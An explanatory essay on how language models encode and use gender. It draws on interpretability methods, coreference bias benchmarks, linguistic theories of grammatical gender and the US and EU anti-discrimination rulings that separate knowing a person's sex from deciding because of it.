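# Separating legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same concept inside a language model: the case of gender

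## What is the difference between knowing a person's gender and using it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly estimating which word should come next. From large amounts of human writing, it learns grammar, facts and the writers' habits, such as calling nurses "she" and carpenters "he". A model needs information about gender to write ordinary English, because pronouns have to match the people they refer to. But few people want a model to guess a stranger's job from her sex, or to mark down her application because of it. Research on whether developers can remove the unwanted use and keep the knowledge draws on linguistics, discrimination law and the study of what happens inside neural networks.

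Take three unfinished sentences, and suppose that the next word is a pronoun for the person who spoke:

- The king said that ...
- The technician, who had hurt her hand, said that ...
- The technician said that ...

"King" means a male ruler, so "he" is right. In "the technician hurt her hand", "her" almost certainly refers to the technician, so "she" is right. If the text doesn't indicate a technician's gender, "they" would be fine, and so would a continuation with no pronoun. If a model strongly favours "he" in that case, the preference comes from a statistical association between technicians and men.

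Gender is factual when a word's meaning fixes it or the text states it, and stereotyped when it is guessed from an association, such as "nurse" with "she". Veloso and Schütze (2026) make much the same distinction in *GKnow*, a collection of test prompts about gender. They also count gender inferred from a first name as factual, while conceding that a name can mislead.

Models differ in which pronoun they favour for an occupation, such as technician, when nothing else indicates gender. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the pronoun that each of ten open models rates most likely for an occupation without any context. For a carpenter, nine models favour "he" and one favours "they". For a cashier, five favour "he", four "she" and one "they". Eight of the ten favour "he" for accountants, architects and bakers alike, which looks more like a general lean towards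 the masculine than a separate association for each job.

Suppose the technician applies for a job and a model scores her application. Her name and CV may leave no doubt that she is a woman, and a summary of her career should call her "she". But she should get the same score as a man with the same record. Getting rid of stereotypes would not be enough, since even correct information about her gender should not affect the score.

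In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether a candidate's gender affects a model's hiring decisions. They gave thirteen models matched candidate profiles for real American job postings, with either a man's or a woman's name, and asked each model to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often. Of the twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Favouring either gender is a use of gender, and Gao and colleagues count both as failures of equal treatment.

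### How a transformer chooses the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum, which is the easiest way to follow it.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. At this stage, "technician" has the same vector in every sentence. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, and a token's revised vector at a given layer is the model's representation of that piece of text.

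Each layer adds two things. The first comes from attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the current position's vector. In the sentence about the hurt hand, a head at the final "that" can put much of its weight on "her", which carries the feminine gender to the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

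Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each of their units responds to some pattern in the vector and, when the pattern is present, adds a vector of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, link these layers to the recall of facts. A unit that responds to "king" could add something that favours "he", and so could a unit that responds to "technician". With x for the vector at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer computes:

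y = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

new x = y + feed-forward(y)

Since layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless one of them happens to cancel it.

At the end, the model compares the final vector h at the last position with a vector u for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product h · u (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). A standard function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. When one compares two words, everything except their own scores cancels out:

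P(he) / P(she) = exp( h · u(he) − h · u(she) )

If the model scores "he" 2 points above "she", "he" is about seven times as probable. Because h is a sum, researchers can calculate how many of those 2 points each attention head and each feed-forward layer contributed directly.

### Tools for looking inside

A *direction* is a line in the space of representations along which a concept varies. To find one for gender, a researcher can average the vectors of many sentences about men, average those of matching sentences about women, and subtract one average from the other. A new vector's position along that line indicates how masculine or feminine the text is. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that models store concepts this way as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

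A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from the vectors a language model uses to represent text. For gender, we might train it on vectors from sentences about kings and queens or uncles and aunts, each labeled with the correct gender. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about gender.

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, which are parts of a representation that each respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as the mention of a female relative. A *sparse autoencoder* finds features in bulk. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, under a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. Ideally, one entry is active on "sister" and "queen" and another on talk of hospitals,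 even if the original vector mixed the two. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no causal part in the model.

The remaining tools change the computation. *Ablation* switches off a component or feature to see how the output changes. To ablate a gender direction g of length one, a researcher replaces each vector x with x − (x · g)g, which removes only the part of x along g. The researcher then checks whether the model still uses "he" for "king".

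*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on "The queen said that", saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it while the model processes "The king said that". If the prediction moves from "he" towards "she", that head's output affects the choice of pronoun. After many such swaps, the researcher may be able to identify a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour, in this case predicting "he" after "king".

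### Encoded and used

A model encodes gender at some layer if a probe can read it from the representations there. It uses gender for an output if changing only the gender, in either the text or the representation, changes that output. Terminology varies across the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reserves "encoded" for information that the model uses, and calls whatever a probe can find "decodable".

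A model carries information for many possible continuations at once, so it may carry information it never uses. When it is halfway through reading an application, the next request might be for a summary, which needs "she", or for a score, which doesn't. The running sum keeps the applicant's gender available either way, and a probe will find it there.

A probe's accuracy can also be misleading. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, so its success shows that a representation correlates with a property, but not what the model does with either. A complex probe can even learn randomly shuffled labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. And a probe trained only on male carpenters and female nurses may be detecting occupation instead of gender. Experiments also show that what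 a probe detects can differ from what affects the model's output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe could detect the gender of the name at the end of a message, though the name had no effect on the reply. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off features that only the probe relied on changed the output far less than switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on.

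Showing that a model uses gender requires changing its internal representation of gender and checking whether its output changes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one gender direction at one layer of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model's forced choice between "male" and "female" shifted as predicted for four occupations.

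An intervention that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a part can normally matter but seem unimportant when someone switches it off. Crude interventions can cause the opposite error by changing the output simply because they push the vectors into a range that never occurs in practice.

Whether a model uses gender depends on the output in question. The same gender direction may determine the pronoun in a summary without influencing a hiring score, or it may affect both. One can hope to block one use and keep another only because use can differ between outputs.

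### WinoBias and Winogender

Changing the gender in the text requires no access to a model's internals. Two groups built tests this way in 2018, both for coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each mentions two people by occupation and contains a pronoun for one of them. The occupations, forty in all, come with US labour statistics, and whichever sex holds the majority of jobs in an occupation counts as its stereotype. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give a matched pair:

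- Pro-stereotypical: The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped her.
- Anti-stereotypical: The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him.

The pronoun refers to the housekeeper both times, since if the carpenter were the one being helped, it would be "himself" or "herself". In the statistics, 89% of housekeepers and 2% of carpenters were women, so the stereotype points to the right answer with "her" and the wrong one with "him". Half of the sentences in WinoBias are like these and can be resolved by grammar alone. The other half require knowledge of the world. A system passes if, in each half, it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

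*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Winogender schemas, 720 sentences built from 120 templates covering sixty occupations. Each sentence mentions two people, only one of whom has an occupation. One template begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger" and continues either "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each sentence also appears with "he" and "they". Ten people judged every sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 718 of them, so the sentences are clear to human readers whichever pronoun is used.

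The original scores come from specialised coreference programs that predate today's language models. The three programs that Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, a standard accuracy measure, for pro-stereotypical sentences than for anti-stereotypical ones. On Winogender, changing "he" to "she" altered a rule-based program's answer for 68% of sentence pairs and a neural program's for 13%. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) cites GPT-4 error rates of 26% on anti-stereotypical questions and 8% on stereotypical ones, with the warning that the test had probably been in the training data.

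Marcuzzi and colleagues tested five open models of up to 32 billion parameters on WinoBias, and all five still did better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Llama-3.1-8B got 89.0% of the pro-stereotypical sentences right and 59.8% of the anti-stereotypical ones. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the five, got 96.7% and 90.0%. When they added mistakes typical of English learners to roughly 30% of the words, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 11.3 points on the anti-stereotypical ones. They attribute this to the mistakes obscuring the sentence structure, so that the model falls back on the stereotype. If so, the stereotyped association was available to the model on clean text too, and a good score there mostly reflects the better cue that sentence structure provides.

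Other results also suggest treating a good score with caution. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) used WinoPron, a revised version of Winogender, and found that preceding text shifted every tested model's choice between masculine and feminine pronouns. WinoBias labels accountants and bakers as stereotypically female because most of them are women, but eight of the ten models in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* default to "he" for these jobs. A model's own association could therefore work against the stereotype WinoBias assigns and make the measured gap smaller than it should be. Rudinger and colleagues said that their own schemas can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence.

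The two tests also don't check whether the model still knows gender. The two sentences about the carpenter differ only in the gender of the pronoun, so a model that could not tell "him" from "her" would give the same answer to both and pass WinoBias perfectly, even though it would have no way to choose between "he" and "she" for the king.

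## Which uses of gender does language itself require?

Languages differ in how often a speaker has to get gender right. In English it matters almost only for pronouns. In Russian the past tense of a verb depends on the gender of its subject, even when the subject is an inanimate object. The verb "lay" is "ležal" for a magazine on a table, "ležala" for a book and "ležalo" for a letter, because the three nouns are masculine, feminine and neuter. A model that lost all its information about gender would therefore make mistakes far more often in Russian than in English.

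### Gender as agreement

Linguists identify gender by its effect on other words. *The dynamics of gender complexity* quotes Charles Hockett's standard definition from 1958: "Genders are classes of nouns reflected in the behavior of associated words." This behaviour is agreement, in which a word changes form to match a noun.

The linguist Greville Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, accepts only agreement as evidence of grammatical gender, meaning that other words in the sentence change to match the noun. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "son" and "daughter", but no other word changes to match them, so Kanuri has no grammatical gender. English pairs such as "poet" and "poetess" wouldn't be enough either. Nor does a noun's ending settle its gender. The Russian word "djadja" (uncle) is masculine because its verb takes the masculine form, even though the noun ends in -a, like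 most feminine nouns.

Kibort and Corbett's *Gender* gives a test for grammatical gender. Two nouns belong to the same agreement class if, when they are in the same number and case, any given adjective or verb always takes the same form with both. Each class is normally a gender. The test does not refer to men or women. Bininj Gun-Wok, a group of dialects in northern Australia, has a vegetable gender as well as masculine, feminine and neuter ones, and Nigerian Fula has around twenty genders. Of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample, 144 have no gender and 50 have two. English counts as having gender only because Corbett treats a pronoun as agreeing with the noun it refers back to, and he calls English unusual because pronouns are its only evidence of gender.

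In languages with masculine and feminine nouns, the gender of a word for a person usually matches that person's sex. But the French word for a guard on duty, "la sentinelle", is feminine. It takes the article "la" and the adjective "fatiguée" ("tired") even when the guard is a man, so neither word indicates the guard's sex.

### Why "das Mädchen" can become "sie"

The German word "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter because the ending "-chen" makes any noun neuter. "A nice girl" is therefore "ein nettes Mädchen", with a neuter adjective. The feminine form, as in "eine nette Frau" (a nice woman), would be wrong with "Mädchen". But a pronoun later in the text can be either neuter "es" (it) or feminine "sie" (she). The possessive can also be either, so "The girl is enjoying her holiday" can be "Das Mädchen genießt seinen Urlaub" (neuter) or "Das Mädchen genießt ihren Urlaub" (feminine).

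Linguists call a noun like this a hybrid, because different words agree with it in different ways. Corbett (2022), in *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, arranges those words in an order that he first proposed in 1979:

attributive > predicate > relative pronoun > personal pronoun

Attributive words, such as "this" or "nice", stand directly with the noun. The predicate is the verb and what goes with it. If p is the share of cases in which a word follows the noun's meaning and not its grammatical class, the Agreement Hierarchy is the claim that p never falls from left to right:

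p(attributive) ≤ p(predicate) ≤ p(relative pronoun) ≤ p(personal pronoun)

For "Mädchen", the first value is zero. The second doesn't exist, since German verbs and the adjectives after them don't change for gender. The relative pronoun is usually neuter ("das Mädchen, das ..."), but the personal pronoun allows more choice. The overview *Agreement, grammatical* lists the neuter pronoun as the one "Mädchen" triggers, but informal usage has largely shifted away from it. In *The effects of modality on gender agreement conflicts in German*, Hübner examined 1,628 pronouns that referred back to nouns of this type in a corpus of German web pages. 88% of them matched the noun's meaning rather than its grammatical gender. The neuter remained mainly in positions closely tied to the noun, such as the relative pronoun.

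The order isn't peculiar to gender. English nouns such as "family" and "committee" are singular in form, but they name several people, so "they" competes with "it". Corbett reports counts for English from a study of 26 such nouns, and for eleven similar nouns in Middle Welsh. The table gives the share of plural agreement, the kind that follows the meaning:

| | Attributive | Predicate | Relative pronoun | Personal pronoun |
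|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken American English | 0% | 9% | 74% | 94% |
| Spoken British English | 0% | 32% | 58% | 72% |
| Middle Welsh | 2% | 9% | 53% | 100% |

Nobody says "these family", some people say "my family are coming", and most people later call the family "them". This pattern describes totals over many sentences, and a single sentence can depart from it.

In Russian, a hybrid noun can take both masculine and feminine agreement in one short sentence. "Vrach" (doctor) is a masculine noun. In "zubnoj vrach prišla" (the dentist has come), the adjective "zubnoj" is masculine to match the noun, but the verb "prišla" is feminine because this dentist is a woman, which a reader can learn only from the verb ending.

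Someone writing about a girl in German therefore needs to know that the noun "Mädchen" is neuter to choose the article, and that the girl is female to use the pronoun "sie". Neither choice requires knowing what girls are typically like.

### Four kinds of gender

Motschenbacher (2008), in *Structural linguistic gender categories and discursive materialization*, distinguishes four ways nouns for people can have gender: grammatical, lexical, referential and social. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, define the same four for use in language technology.

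- Grammatical gender is the noun's agreement class, as with neuter "Mädchen".
- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs".
- Referential gender is the gender that a text gives to a particular person, most often through a pronoun. "Her" does this in "the technician hurt her hand".
- Social gender is what people expect of men and women, including which jobs they do.

A word can have lexical gender without referring to anyone who has a referential gender. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" refers to no particular person, but "his" still follows from the meaning of "son". Social gender differs from both. On hearing "My cousin is a librarian", many English speakers conclude that the cousin is a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" means a woman and English has no agreement that could have indicated the cousin's gender.

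Factual gender covers lexical and referential gender, and a stereotype is social gender used as a guess. Veloso and Schütze took their two categories from this literature, renaming lexical gender "factual" and social gender "stereotypical". The border between the two isn't fixed. Cao and Daumé point out that "actress" means a woman, while "actor" means a man for some English speakers and only suggests one for others. A researcher who sorts words into factual and stereotyped lists will therefore disagree with some speakers wherever they put "actor".

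Referential gender is also limited evidence of how a person lives. Some men who perform in drag are called "she" on stage and "he" at home. A writer choosing the next pronoun needs to know how the text refers to the performer, which may differ from how the performer lives offstage.

A story told in Tsez, a language of Dagestan, has three of the four kinds of gender. A rooster is married to a hen, and a frog comes between them. Tsez puts all animals in one grammatical gender, so verbs take the same form for all three characters. "Rooster" and "hen" have a lexical gender, but "frog" does not. Tsez speakers still agree that the frog is female because of what they expect of marriages and affairs, although a male frog would also be grammatical.

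Of the four, only social gender is never needed to form a correct sentence. No rule of English or German refers to the proportion of nurses who are women. But people may not store social gender separately. *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference* (Ackerman, 2019) proposes three tiers of gender: grammatical gender, a person's gender in society, and between them "conceptual" gender, the gender a reader has assigned to the person under discussion. The reader can infer it from the meaning of "king", from a pronoun or from a stereotype about surgeons. On this account, readers check English pronouns mainly against conceptual gender. If Ackerman is right, readers store gender information in the same place whether it comes from fact or stereotype, so we should not assume that a language model stores the two separately.

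### Ruling someone out and guessing

Readers use gender to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The king phoned the housekeeper because she was running late", the pronoun "she" rules out the king, so it must refer to the housekeeper.

If the sentence has a carpenter instead of a king, "she" is still more likely to be the housekeeper, but only because few carpenters are women. The stereotype is a default that holds until something in the text contradicts it.

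A small calculation makes the difference visible. Suppose that the rest of the sentence gives both people an equal chance of being the one who was late, and that a reader expects "she" for each of them as often as women hold the job. By Bayes' rule:

P(carpenter | she) = P(she | carpenter) / [ P(she | carpenter) + P(she | housekeeper) ]

With the WinoBias labour statistics for the two jobs, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.89), or about 2%. For the king, the numerator is zero, so the result is 0%. The constraint and the default are therefore nearly impossible to distinguish using this sentence alone.

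Legitimate and illegitimate uses of the default can be told apart once the text states the carpenter's gender. If the carpenter is "a woman from Leeds", P(she | carpenter) rises from 0.02 to 1, and the chance that "she" refers to the carpenter rises from 2% to 53%. A reader who still uses 0.02 is clearly making an error by letting the default override a stated fact. Using 0.02 when the text didn't state the carpenter's gender was a reasonable bet about the sentence, though an unwelcome one for the carpenter.

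Constraints can also be overridden, but it takes a more unusual context. "At the farmhouse, the cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen" sounds wrong, or like a deliberate insult. The same sentence set at a Halloween party is fine, because "cowgirl" now describes a costume. Ackerman uses this pair to argue that English pronouns depend on more than a feature attached to the noun. So constraints differ from defaults partly in strength. An ordinary remark can cancel the assumption that a carpenter is a man, while for "cowgirl" the context has to change how the word is used.

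### What human readers do with a stereotype

Psychologists have measured both effects in people, mostly with reflexive pronouns. "Herself" in "The electrician taught herself" can only refer to the electrician, so any trouble readers have with it comes from the gender mismatch, not from doubt about who is meant.

The Cognitive Neuroscience of Language Lab at the University of Washington recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 14 men and 14 women as they read sentences in which a pronoun referred to an earlier noun. Some pronouns contradicted the noun's definition, as "herself" does after "uncle". Others contradicted only a stereotype, as "himself" does after "babysitter". Both produced a P600, a positive wave that typically starts about half a second after a word and also follows grammatical errors. The wave was larger when the pronoun contradicted a definition than when it contradicted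 a stereotype. Women showed a larger response than men to both.

After each sentence, the participants judged whether it was acceptable. Even when they accepted a sentence that violated a stereotype, the pronoun had still produced a P600 wave. So a person can see nothing wrong with a male babysitter and still react to him as an anomaly. But the P600 can also reflect the effort of fitting a word into its context, so the result doesn't show that readers mistook the stereotype for a rule of grammar.

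An eye-tracking experiment published in 2004 tested whether earlier context prevents the reaction. In its first part, 40 students at the University of Massachusetts read single sentences about 24 roles that other people had rated as strongly male or strongly female. Including any time spent looking back, they took 624 milliseconds to get past the few words after the pronoun when it went against the stereotype and 546 when it matched. They also looked back from those words more often after a mismatch, in 14% of cases compared with 7%.

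In the second part, 36 students read short paragraphs. In one version the electrician "was cautious and carefully secured the ladder", and in the other the electrician "was a cautious woman who carefully secured her ladder". Two sentences later, both versions included the sentence "The electrician taught herself a lot". When the paragraph had not indicated the character's gender, "herself" slowed readers by 143 milliseconds compared with "himself", again averaged over male and female roles. When it had, the difference was 21 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance.

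A mismatch with the stereotype had still slowed the readers, but earlier, when they first came to the word "woman" or "man". It slowed them by 61 milliseconds, and they looked back in 15% of cases, against 6% when the word matched the stereotype. After that, they knew the electrician was a woman, so "herself" fitted. Spanish readers showed the same pattern in an earlier experiment, where the gender came from the grammar. "La carpintera" (the female carpenter) slowed them down at once, but a later "she" did not.

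The researchers couldn't tell whether the stereotype became active at the word "electrician" or only when the reader had to connect "electrician" with "herself". They also didn't test how long the correction lasts beyond two sentences. Another experiment provides evidence that the association is quick and hard to suppress. People saw a word such as "nurse" or "mechanic" and then a pronoun, and they responded faster when the pronoun matched the stereotype, even if their only task was to say whether the second word was a pronoun.

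So people who understand a text about a female electrician also hold the stereotype that electricians are men. Finding the same association in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model reads worse than a person. That depends on when the association determines the interpretation. In the eye-tracking study, it no longer did once the text had stated the gender, which is a reasonable minimum to ask of a model. For some purposes this isn't enough, because the same readers assumed that an electrician was male whenever the text didn't specify. A model that matched them exactly would make that assumption in every application that didn't mention gender.

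### When the grammar itself suggests men

In languages such as French and German, a masculine plural can refer to men or to a mixed group. The French "les musiciens" can describe an orchestra in which half the players are women. In principle, this generic masculine carries no information about anyone's sex, just as the feminine noun "sentinelle" (guard) carries none about the guard's sex.

In practice, readers seem to take a masculine form as information about gender even when it is meant generically. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues state this conclusion in the title of their paper, *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted: when beauticians, musicians, and mechanics are all men*. Beauticians are the most revealing example, because the stereotype for them is female. Hellinger and Bußmann, in *Gender across languages*, call such forms "false generics".

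*On the Semantic Content of Grammatical Gender* compares masculine role words paired with a woman and feminine role words paired with a man. Readers slowed down more when a woman followed a masculine word than when a man followed a feminine one. If the masculine were neutral, the woman should have slowed them less.

Even gender that grammar requires can have harmful effects. A writer of French has to choose a gender for "musicians", and the conventional masculine leads readers to think of men. This inference comes from the required form rather than a belief about musicians, so removing stereotypes about occupations would not change it.

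### "They" and the limits of two values

The discussion so far has treated gender as a choice between "he" and "she". "They" doesn't fit that choice because it has at least three uses. It can refer to several people, to one person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, or to a particular person whose pronoun is "they". In the last case, the pronoun is a stated fact, just as "she" is for the technician who hurt her hand.

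A single number on a scale from "he" to "she" can't distinguish a person whose gender is unknown from someone who goes by "they", because both seem to belong in the middle. The difference affects how to read later pronouns. A later "she" adds information if the text has left a technician's gender open, but if the text has established that the technician goes by "they", it either refers to somebody else or misgenders the technician. The scale also has no place for neopronouns such as "ze" and "xey", which Cao and Daumé trace back to at least the 1970s.

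Readers do not find "they" fully neutral. In a rating study, people found "them" less natural for a mechanic than for a cyclist, and least natural for a spokeswoman. The pronoun sounded worse even when the noun only suggested a gender, as "mechanic" does, rather than specifying one. Names have a similar effect. "That surgeon operated on three of their patients" sounds better to many speakers than "Jonathan operated on three of their patients". Yet some people with names like Jonathan go by "they", and a reader has to learn this about each person. Grammatical gender in other languages offers little help, since Ackerman knows of no language with more than two grammatical genders for people, even in cultures that recognise more than two genders.

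Cao and Daumé also describe how a legitimate use of gender can do harm when a system applies it too strictly. Suppose that software extracts work experience from CVs, and that one candidate has transitioned and changed his pronouns. An old reference calls him "she". A program that treats gender as an unbreakable constraint will treat the reference as describing someone else and leave that experience out of his record. This error requires no stereotype about occupations, only the assumption that a person has one gender, which never changes and always matches the pronoun.

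## How does anti-discrimination law separate permitted from forbidden uses of sex?

Anti-discrimination law, not grammar, determines whether an employer may mark the technician down for being a woman. The law mostly regulates reliance on sex rather than awareness of it. An interviewer can hardly avoid noticing that the technician is a woman, and breaks no law by noticing, but it is illegal to reject her for that reason.

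Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Governments must also obey the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, which allows a law to classify people by sex only if the classification is "substantially related" to an important objective. This test is known as intermediate scrutiny, and the test for race is much stricter.

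### Knowing someone's sex and deciding because of it

Massachusetts used to rank every military veteran who passed a civil service exam above all other candidates. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, took an exam in 1973 and ended up behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower scores. The legislators must have known that the preference would mostly help men, but in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) the Supreme Court upheld it. The justices reasoned that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature would have had to choose the policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The justices relied partly on the fact that the preference also disadvantaged the many men who had never served.

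An employer can also discriminate without knowing any applicant's sex or race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court imagined an application form with a single box for applicants to tick if they are black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even if he never learns which description fits any applicant, because his rule makes hiring depend on race and religion.

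So awareness of a person's sex is neither sufficient nor necessary for discrimination. Likewise, finding gender in a model's representations with a probe doesn't prove that the model discriminates, just as showing that the interviewer noticed the technician was a woman doesn't prove that the interviewer discriminated.

### Why a true average is no defence

Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more to fund. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. The women sued, and although nobody disputed the statistics, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978).

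The justices started from the words "any individual" in Title VII. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had paid more throughout their careers without getting anything in return. Even a true generalisation about women therefore did not justify charging a particular woman more. The justices added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and Congress had plainly outlawed pensions priced by race. They also noted that heavier smoking among men might explain much of the gap in life expectancy between the sexes, in which case the department was using sex as a substitute for smoking.

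One objection is that equal contributions make men subsidise women. The justices replied that all group insurance involves such subsidies, as when unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones.

The European Union reached a similar result in 2011 by a different route. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states keep price differences based on accurate actuarial data. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court ruled on the narrow ground that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the judges on the case, had argued more broadly that insurers use sex as a stand-in for habits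 and circumstances that are harder to measure.

These rulings distinguish between two uses of the same statistic. Because only 2% of carpenters are women, a reader can sensibly guess that "she" in a sentence about a carpenter and a housekeeper means the housekeeper. But an employer who doubts a female carpenter's application for that reason breaks the law, even if the figure is accurate.

### The but-for test

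*Manhart* also supplied what the justices called a simple test, which is whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for her sex. *Bostock* applied this test to firings over sexual orientation and gender identity, neither of which Title VII mentions. Gerald Bostock, one of the three employees in the case, lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. Another, Aimee Stephens, lost hers at a funeral home after she told her employer that she would start living as a woman.

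In the majority opinion, Justice Gorsuch changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. In his example, two employees are both attracted to men and are alike in every way except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. It need not be the only cause or the main one, since most events have many but-for causes. An employer can also violate Title VII even if it treats women well overall. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire mothers of small children but hired fathers. The Court applied Title VII even though at least three quarters of the people the company hired for the job were women.

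The dissenters in *Bostock* disagreed with the majority about what to hold constant when changing an employee's sex. Changing a gay man's sex but keeping his attraction to men gives a straight woman, whom the employer would have kept. Keeping the attribute "gay" instead gives a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. Justice Alito argued that an employer who objects to homosexuality cares about the second comparison, so sex makes no difference. The majority answered that an employer can't apply a rule against gay employees without considering sex, since "gay" means attracted to people of one's own sex. I see no neutral way to choose between the comparisons using the test alone, because the choice depends on a prior view of which attributes belong to sex.

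An employer often has several reasons for a decision. Price Waterhouse, an accounting firm, considered 88 people for partnership in 1982, and Ann Hopkins was the only woman. She had helped win a government contract worth about $25 million. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a legitimate concern. But one called her "macho", another suggested "a course at charm school", and a partner who supported her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The firm put her candidacy on hold.

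In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court treated these remarks as evidence of sex discrimination. The partners knew Hopkins was not a typical woman and held it against her, so correcting their beliefs about her would not have helped. The justices ruled that once an employee shows that sex played a part in a decision, the employer has to prove that it would have made the same decision without considering sex. Congress made the rule stricter in 1991. An employer is now liable if sex was a "motivating factor", and proving that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the employee can recover.

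The difference matters for a model that gives scores. Suppose it gives the technician 58 points, would have given a man with her record 62, and rejects everyone below 70. Her sex lowered her score but is not a but-for cause of her rejection, so a test that compares only final decisions would not detect the effect.

The same rules protect men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that members of a majority group don't have to provide more evidence of discrimination than other plaintiffs. The same standard would therefore apply to the ten newer models that favoured women in Gao and colleagues' experiment as to models that favoured men.

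### When a decision may depend on sex

Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs in which sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business reasonably needs someone of a particular sex in the job to operate normally. The exception also covers religion and national origin, but not race.

Alabama relied on Title VII's exception for jobs where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification" to keep women out of guard jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its maximum-security prisons for men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court sided with Alabama because the prisons were exceptionally violent and held sex offenders among the other inmates. The majority thought a female guard's sex could itself provoke attacks and so weaken security. Justice Marshall objected that this punished women for how men might behave and rested on an old myth of women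 as seductive objects. The justices disagreed about whether the state had shown a fact about the job or repeated a stereotype.

The Court was stricter in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). A battery manufacturer barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could document infertility, because lead can harm a fetus. Fertile men could keep working with lead, despite evidence that it harms male reproduction too. The justices ruled that the company's sincere concern didn't make an openly sex-based rule neutral. The exception covers only a worker's ability to do the job, and fertile women made batteries as well as other workers did.

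Courts allow more room for differences between the sexes in equal protection cases. The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men, and Virginia argued that its harsh training didn't suit most women. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Court accepted that the training might not suit most women, or most men, but ruled that the state could not exclude the women who wanted it and could manage it. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Court, rejected "overbroad generalizations" about the talents and preferences of each sex. But she also called the physical differences between men and women enduring, and thirty years later the Court quoted that passage to justify a sex-based rule.

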